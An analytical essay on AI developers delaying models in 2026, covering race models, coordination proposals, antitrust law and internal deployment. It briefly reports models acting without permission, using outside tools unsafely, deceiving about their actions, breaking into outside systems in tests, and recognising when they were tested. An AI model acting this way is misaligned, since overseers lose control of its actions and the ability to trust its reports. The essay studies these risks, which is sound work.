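On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. In tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor.

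Jain said the model had improved in "laziness", meaning that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. The improvement and the faults may be related, since a model that has learned to persist may also carry on when it should stop and ask. Customers want persistence, so a commercial improvement may have made the model less safe. OpenAI chose not to sell the model.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. If OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 at the start of October, customers waited about seven weeks longer than planned for an update. If it had meant to launch at the end of October, they waited about two and a half weeks longer. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If so,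 cancelling a release did not leave OpenAI behind on that kind of work.

Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an extremely high bar for those it ships to users. A model can therefore fall short of the bar for release and still be good enough for internal work. OpenAI may have kept using GPT-6.1, or learning from it, after the cancellation.

### What Anthropic postponed in November

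News reports on Anthropic's 30 November announcement differed on what the company had delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described a delay to the training of the next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), published by the news site CyberScoop, described a delay to a model's public release and its use by employees.

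Anthropic did all of these things, but the six-week figure applies only to training. In a post introducing the essay, which Freedom Bunker reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", and pretraining is the first stage of training. The passage Johnson quotes about the other two measures contains no number of weeks. The essay also describes a new waiting period before Anthropic uses a model in research.

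| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the model's security and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse are good enough | The filters fell short of what more capable models require |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue tests and strengthen monitoring |
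| Use of any new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, with safety work exempt | To let people study a model before it helps build the next |

The 14-day wait is the only one of these measures aimed directly at acceleration, because it interrupts the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei calls it an experiment. It is short, and Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

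Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese models.

Anthropic told investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. A month later, one critic on X called the delay a missed deadline that Anthropic was passing off as restraint. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will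 be able to confirm when training starts. Anthropic could already have been behind schedule and used the extra weeks for security work.

The delay did not clearly hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes. Any loss would come later, because Anthropic works on several generations of models at once. It could release Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November while postponing the start of a model that customers would not have seen for months.

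### Did rivals slow down or speed up?

No rival has publicly cited any of these delays as its reason for holding back a model. OpenAI came closest to imitating one when it launched Astra in September. Like Anthropic with Mythos, it limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected users and planned to extend them first to people working on defense. But OpenAI's own framework required strong safeguards for such a model, so it might have done the same if Mythos had never existed.

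There is no clear sign that rivals sped up either. A company can exploit a competitor's delay within days by bringing a launch forward, cutting prices or courting the competitor's customers, but it can't train a new frontier model that fast. Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November, while OpenAI had no new Astra until 17 November. But Google must have done most of the work on at least the first of the four before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. If any of these delays caused a rival to invest more or less in its next model, the effect would appear many months later.

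Rivals also had little public information at the time. OpenAI announced its September pause on 25 September, five days after it began, so Anthropic had no public announcement to respond to when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI let another three weeks go by after the pause ended before it told anyone. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol minutes after Opus 5.5. A rival watching OpenAI's products that week would have seen no sign of a slowdown.

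This secrecy matters if the race is a stag hunt, where each developer will be careful only if it trusts the others to be careful too. If rivals learn about a pause only after it ends, it gives them no reason to slow down while it lasts. It may still make them more patient next time, if they believe the company's account.

The cases tell us more about how a delay affects the developer. In the race models, a leader cuts its precautions because it fears losing everything to a close rival. OpenAI cancelled a finished model and seven weeks later, by its own account, had one that beat Anthropic's on at least one test. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for four months and then completed the largest initial public offering on record. Delays of a few weeks or months evidently didn't ruin either company. Both are unusually strong, though, and a smaller developer might lose its customers or funding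 in the same time.

### Why six cases cannot establish cause

Almost any delay will now coincide with a rival's launch. Between 22 September and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI made at least seven launches that competed with OpenAI: Claude Opus 5.5, four Gemini 4 models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the joint release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That is about one every eight days. If launches fall at random at this rate, the chance that at least one occurs during a delay of *t* days is

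1 − e^(−*t*/8)

The chance that at least one rival launches a model is about 75% during an 11-day pause and more than 99% during a six-week delay. These figures are rough because real launches tend to cluster, but a rival is likely to launch during such a delay even if no company reacts to another.

It is also hard to tell whether one developer is reacting to another or both are responding to similar problems. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during tests, and both companies interrupted some of their work. Each had reason enough to do so because of its own incidents, though the dates alone might make it look as if one had followed the other's example.

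Rivals may influence how long a delay lasts. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to fix a model but releases it after five because a competitor is about to launch. The record then shows a five-week delay followed by a rival's launch, as if the rival had taken advantage of the delay, when the expected launch had actually shortened it. GPT-6.2 came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the public record does not show whether OpenAI chose that date for its safety work, for publicity or for neither reason.

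All six cases also come from two companies, which chose to disclose them. A developer may be more willing to announce a delay when it has a comfortable lead, or when the announcement helps it with investors and lawmakers. Delays that went badly, or that managers abandoned when a rival appeared, are less likely to become public. The known cases may therefore make holding back look easier than it usually is.

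A rival's internal plans would be much better evidence of a reaction than its launch dates. If Google moved its planned dates for launches and training runs soon after 28 September, and its staff recorded GPT-6.1's cancellation as the reason, that would be direct evidence, whether the dates moved earlier or later. Anthropic's training delay suits such a study better than most because the company's prospectus establishes a date by which every competitor could have known about the delay.

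## Can one developer's delay help, or must all of them slow down?

A developer that is ahead can delay a model by less than its lead and still be first. No rival has an equally capable model while it waits, so the world's most advanced AI arrives later. If the delay outlasts the lead, a rival reaches the same level anyway, and further waiting only changes who is in front.

### How much delay a lead allows

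In the simplest case, rivals keep to their schedules whatever the leader does. If the leader is ahead by *L* and delays by *d*, the frontier advances later by the smaller of the two.

| Leader's lead | It delays by six weeks | It delays by six months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Frontier six weeks later; leader still about 10.5 months ahead | Frontier six months later; leader still six months ahead |
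| Three months | Frontier six weeks later; leader still about seven weeks ahead | Frontier three months later; former leader three months behind |
| None | Frontier no later; developer six weeks behind | Frontier no later; developer six months behind |

These figures describe a training pause. A release delay postpones only what customers and rivals can see, and the developer keeps its technical lead.

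A follower's delay does not change the frontier. It can still help indirectly by lengthening the leader's lead, since in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader with a longer lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But the follower cannot control whether the leader uses the extra time for precautions.

How long developers can wait also depends on how many of them wait together. If Amodei's estimates of their leads are right, one American developer could usually wait no more than a few months before another passed it, and all American developers together could wait no more than six to 12 months before a Chinese developer caught up.

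Anthropic has acknowledged the limits of acting alone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which the company wrote that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its six-week training delay in November was a smaller step it could take alone.

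This arithmetic leaves out how rivals respond. They might relax when the leader slows down, or they might see a chance to overtake it.

### Three developers in a takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers going through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, and takeoff lasts 18 months.

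In the model, halving a developer's research share from 50% to 25% delays it by only about four months. The delay is small because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

Every month of takeoff carries some danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Part of the danger comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

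Developers who slow down therefore reach each stage knowing more about safety, but they also spend longer exposed to the danger at that stage. Gan calls the sum of the monthly risks cumulative hazard. A risk of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12 points, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. If all three developers went from full speed to taking a month longer, the extra knowledge would remove about 10.8 points and the extra exposure would add about 2.6, a net reduction of 8.3 points after rounding.

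At the end of takeoff, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a developer's chances but doesn't guarantee the prize. Against two rivals who are tied with each other, a developer wins 55% of the time with a one-year lead, about 39% with a three-month lead and 33% with no lead (the 39% figure follows from Gan's formula).

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them have. When one developer slows down, its rivals share the benefit without giving anything up, so each developer has too little reason to slow down. The next table compares the gains and losses from one more month of delay at the racing pace. One point of hazard lowers a developer's expected payoff by about 1%, so the figures can be compared directly.

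| One more month of delay | One developer alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each from lower hazard | 2.75 | 8.25 |
| Cost of receiving its payoff later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost of worse odds of winning the prize | 2.5 | 0 |

A developer that slows down alone from the racing pace gains exactly as much as it loses, so it has no reason to do so. Under a common rule, each developer gains 8.25 and loses only 0.25, because slowing down equally leaves everyone's odds unchanged. The three would keep slowing down until another month of delay gained each of them only 0.25.

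| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may delay takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan chose the common rule that is best for the three developers, ignoring losses to anyone else. In his model, even entirely selfish companies would want to slow down a great deal if they could be sure the others would too. But a research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and few governments would consider a rule that stretches takeoff to almost six years. The one-year version is easier to imagine, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at nearly half.

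The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other. With both, developers choose to put 50% of their computing power into research. Without the prize, they would choose 0.33%. If they still competed for the prize but counted all of the danger their research added, they would choose 3.1%.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three slows down and the other two respond as they like.

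| The restrained developer's research share | Its rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three chose the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One developer's near-halt cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, about 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three. That would be a large benefit from one company's decision, but most of it comes from Gan's assumption that each developer produces a third of the danger, rather than from the rivals' response. By his formulas, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%. If the danger depended only on the most advanced model, two racing developers would be about as dangerous as three, and one developer's restraint would achieve much less.

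If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals might even speed up. Their response depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what each developer has without it. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times as much, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In Gan's baseline, the ratio is exactly three, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals. This is less encouraging than the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down too.

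A voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would not last either, because each developer could gain by secretly speeding up while the others kept their word.

### The assumptions behind Gan's figures

Gan calls his numbers illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgments, not measurements. He also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and then set the strength of competition in the model to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it can't show that competition between AI companies is that strong.

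If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The calibration fails when the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the ignored danger would push developers past the 50% share even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those answers are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

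The calibration also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then makes 50% a stable choice. The same danger is concentrated in a shorter time, so hurrying through it reduces exposure more. If Gan instead keeps competition at its baseline strength, developers in a nine-month takeoff race as fast as the model allows.

The most important assumption behind a delay is that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, slowing down would only prolong exposure to the risk, so no racing developer would choose it and no common rule would require it.

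Gan finds one alternative to a rule for all developers. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the slow pace out of self-interest. He treats this as an ideal. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which restarts the race, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### When rivals respond to each other

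Gan's developers choose one pace and stick to it, so they can't reward a rival's patience or punish its haste. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe to build, at a steady rate below that top speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm exceeds the safe level, in which case a disaster could end both firms' profits.

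The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. One of the paper's examples has safety advance at half the top speed. A firm's profits grow by 2 for each unit of its own progress and shrink by 1 for each unit of its rival's (in proportion to their size). Racing produces an extra half unit of progress per period compared with pacing, which gives two thresholds:

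- If both firms race, each gains ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in profit growth compared with pacing together. If the risk of disaster from racing is below 0.5 per period, they race.
- If its rival races regardless, a firm that slows down gives up ½ × 2 = 1. If the risk is above 1, it is better off slowing down even then, and endless racing by both firms is no longer stable.

Between 0.5 and 1, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in a stag hunt. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it is sure the other will.

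In this middle range, a leader's delay can change the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that slows to the pace of safety and lets its rival catch up. If the rival does the same, the two stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety. In their example, with a risk of 0.9, a leader that tries this against a rival that never slows down gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only 1.5%, but a company that maximizes profit would still not accept it without some chance that the rival would slow down too.

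Progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 90% of top speed instead of half, the two thresholds would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would gain little by racing. Restraint is hardest when capability is already far beyond what is safe. The leader then keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the firms exposed in the meantime.

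### Why hidden models make restraint harder

A firm that promises to keep AI development in step with safety can break its promise unnoticed until it releases the result. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. If safety advances at half the top speed of development and the lag is six months, a cheating firm can gain a lead equal to three months' progress at top speed before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead once the rival starts racing.

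In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. At higher risks it lasts however long the lag is, and at lower risks it fails even when the lag is short.

This creates a problem for release delays, because the longer a developer keeps a finished model secret, as Anthropic did with Mythos for about two months, the less its rivals know about its progress. A developer that wants others to slow down would do better to hold back the product but disclose its capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a close race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once and can't respond to one another's choices.

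Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to report on a company's unreleased models. This would remove most of the lag if the evaluators were allowed to tell rivals or the public what they found.

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If each firm learns this only after a long delay, both may keep racing forever, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops, and disaster is then certain.

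Better information doesn't always help, though, because firms that can detect a stop quickly may each prefer to wait for the other to stop first. If the two trust each other only moderately, an early stop can be stable when detection is slow, unstable when it is somewhat faster, and stable again when it is very fast. With low trust, they race to disaster in every case. These models assume two firms that agree on the size of the risk, but real developers disagree about it.

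### Proposals for a common rule

Since 2023, people inside and outside the industry have proposed several ways for developers to slow down together.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | How others would check | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI developers | It asked for a verifiable pause but set out no method | A six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4 |
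| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody yet | It asks for work on the necessary tools | None yet |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Frontier developers in the United States, then in other countries | Embedded evaluators and independent audits | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

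Eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the first of these. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's terms, Amodei thinks a month of delay produces much more safety knowledge now than it would have then. He may be underrating the earlier period, since OpenAI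 used the months before GPT-4's launch to make the model refuse more harmful requests, although that work did more to prevent misuse than loss of control.

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The tools would let governments and companies slow down later, but the letter doesn't require anybody to do so now. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, which required little of them because the letter set no limit.

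Some signatories want more than the letter asks for. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers must coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Other signatories, such as AI policy writer Dean Ball, have a mild slowdown in mind. Ball wants a temporary one in which AI would still advance much faster than it does today.

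Ball's remark appears in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, along with an argument that a developer should stop even if others don't. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, believes the situation is already so dangerous that no one should do capabilities research at a frontier developer. He argues that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each one that stops makes it easier for the others to stop. His view corresponds to the high-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced that the danger was that great, though recent incidents had made him less sure.

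### A speed limit for self-improving AI

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping to resolve any legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

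The evaluators would check what a company does during training as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported pacing in general without endorsing the whole plan. Altman promised to match only the evaluators, and having them doesn't require a company to slow down.

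In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, testing and auditing, and to host embedded evaluators. It would also limit self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

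According to Freedom Bunker, he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Unlike a single delay, this wait would apply to every generation. Even if training took no time, the cycle of each model helping to build the next could repeat only four to six times a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26 cycles a year. By comparison, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects fully automated AI research to produce a substantial new advance at least every 24 hours.

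The rule would not limit how much more capable each generation is than the last, and a developer could keep using older models for research in the meantime. Inspectors would also need to know what a developer's models were working on, which only people inside the company can see.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have this power. He also expects the largest developers to write the rules and shut out newcomers. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models would mainly affect the leading developers, but smaller companies would have reason to worry if lawmakers later extended it to them.

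### An accord without a speed limit

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and a team to make sure the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. Its text suggests that the steps might later become law.

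Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. It could still make the race safer if the audits led companies to do more safety research. In his model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% of computing power to 25%, they put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

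A fivefold increase in safety research is far more than the accord requires, so the first figure is a generous estimate of what the accord could achieve. But Gan's developers can take computing power from customers without losing any revenue, so they can speed up more easily than a real company could.

Auditors also have trouble judging whether a model is safe. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that outside researchers were testing it, and that the researchers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. An inspector could more easily check whether a company had waited 60 days than whether its model was safe, though waiting would not show that the model was safe.

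### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law could prevent developers from agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

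The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has agreed to nothing. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and others would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The scheme would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with an auditor instead of a direct agreement with the others, but one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output.

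Rivals need commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties before they can trust one another to pause, but an antitrust prosecutor could present all of these as evidence of an agreement. A safety justification might not help. The US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Even a company that expected to win in court might not want years of litigation and the risk of paying triple damages.

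The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could issue guidance on when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. Hammond proposes a narrow exemption, modeled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, for an industry agreement under which companies could fund independent inspections and enforce coordinated delays. Gan argues that a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices and could leave more computing power for customers.

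Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation takes time, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Testing standards would probably raise fewer legal problems than a shared limit on speed, but the limit is the part that would slow the race.

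### Would China overtake?

A limit that applied only in the United States would use up the American lead over China. If each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, a six-month lead would cover two or three waits, and a one-year lead four to six. Gan's common rule lengthens takeoff by 51 months, which is far longer than either lead. Even the version capped at a one-year delay would use up the longest lead in Amodei's range.

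That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. Some of their progress comes from distilling American models, so a slower American frontier might slow them too. Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing model theft and curbing unauthorized training on the models' answers. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

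Neither government welcomed the September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper's reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while favoring chip policies meant to keep it behind.

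Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute that racing makes the United States safer. They argue that the United States might lose the race, and that the winner, whichever country it was, might lose control of what it built. The race could also make war more likely by encouraging countries to automate nuclear decisions and by making each afraid of falling behind. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing.

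If they are right about China's intentions, the United States can show more restraint than its lead alone would justify. But those intentions could change, and American officials would need a way to notice. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn about the other's accidents, but a limit on the speed of AI development would also require each to know what the other's developers were training.

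## How can a delay fail or do harm?

A release delay may not slow AI development even if no rival takes advantage of it, because the developer's own staff can keep using the model. A delay can also do harm by making later progress faster or by giving more influence to a less careful company.

### Unreleased models at work

If a withheld model helps to build its successor, the successor can still arrive on schedule. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because what a company does with its own models determines which ones the public gets later, and when.

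Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the real gain was probably somewhat smaller, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The poll also doesn't isolate the withheld model's effect, because without it the staff would still have had older versions of Claude.

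Anthropic has since tried to measure Claude's part in its research more systematically. It sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

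OpenAI published comparable figures in September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). All the figures below are the companies' own.

| Self-reported figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Claude models made the ratings |
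| OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday in mid-August | Measures running time, not results |
| More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention | An automatic classifier judged success |

None of these figures measures the pace of research as a whole, which depends on the parts that AI has not sped up. Anthropic found, for example, that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

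1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If AI did 60% of the work eight times as fast (the 60% is made up for illustration), research as a whole would go about 2.1 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with much larger gains in coding. Globaia, a website that summarizes METR's study, adds that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, not from AI making major contributions by itself.

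A release delay leaves this internal speed-up in place and may lengthen the developer's lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers work twice as fast with the new model and one and a half times as fast with the models already on sale. In a four-month period, the developer does work that would have taken eight months at the old pace, with or without the delay. Its rivals could also do eight months' worth if they had access to the new model, but the delay limits them to six.

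A longer lead isn't necessarily bad, because in *Racing to the Precipice* it allows more precautions. But a company may withhold a model simply to stay ahead. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company may gain more from using its best model than from selling it. Keeping the model off the market would also deny competitors its help. To outsiders, this strategy would look the same as a delay for safety.

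Some models may never reach the public. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plan to release a "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Samuel Hammond, quoted on thezvi, expects new models to be "private by default" if developers start producing them every day.

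Internal use can also be less safe than public use. Stix and colleagues point out that companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which obey harmful requests, and that a company has less commercial reason to fix a fault no customer will see. They acknowledge that much of this is speculation, because companies publish little about internal use. The law covers some of the danger, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear.

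A release delay affects rivals, investors and outside researchers, but a developer that also wants to slow its own research has to restrict its staff. OpenAI did so for 11 days in September, and Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Overhang after a pause

Overhang is unused potential that allows faster progress after a restriction ends. During a training pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When training resumes, a developer can use both at once.

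A release delay creates little overhang of this kind because the developer keeps using its chips. It may also free some chips for research, since an unreleased model has no customers to serve. But the delay can leave the public unprepared. If a developer withholds two generations of a model and releases the third, people have to adjust to three generations of progress at once.

In February 2023, Sam Altman used overhang to argue for reaching AGI early. His post *Planning for AGI and beyond* distinguishes the time until the first AGI from the speed of the "takeoff" that follows, in which much more powerful systems appear. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" of the four combinations. He thought developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. He also expected a smaller overhang in computing power, which would slow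 the takeoff and leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

Altman's argument implies that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff is unlikely, because chips would accumulate during the wait. It doesn't show that this outcome would be undesirable. The more that extra chips speed up research, the more of the pause they would offset.

In Gan's takeoff model, computing power keeps growing even during a pause. At any given level of capability, four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. The table gives a rough estimate, calculated from Gan's formulas, of how a six-month halt in capability research would affect a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months.

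| Halt begins | Takeoff ends | Net delay | Time for the remaining progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | After 20.4 months | 2.4 months | 14.4 months instead of 18 |
| After 12 months | After 22.4 months | 4.4 months | 4.4 months instead of 6 |
| After 15 months | After 23.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.2 months instead of 3 |

Overhang cancels more than half of the early halt but only about a seventh of the latest one. In all of these cases, the takeoff ends no sooner than it would have without a halt, so overhang is not a reason to think a pause brings advanced AI forward. It does support Altman's concern about speed, since the remaining progress takes 20% to 28% less time.

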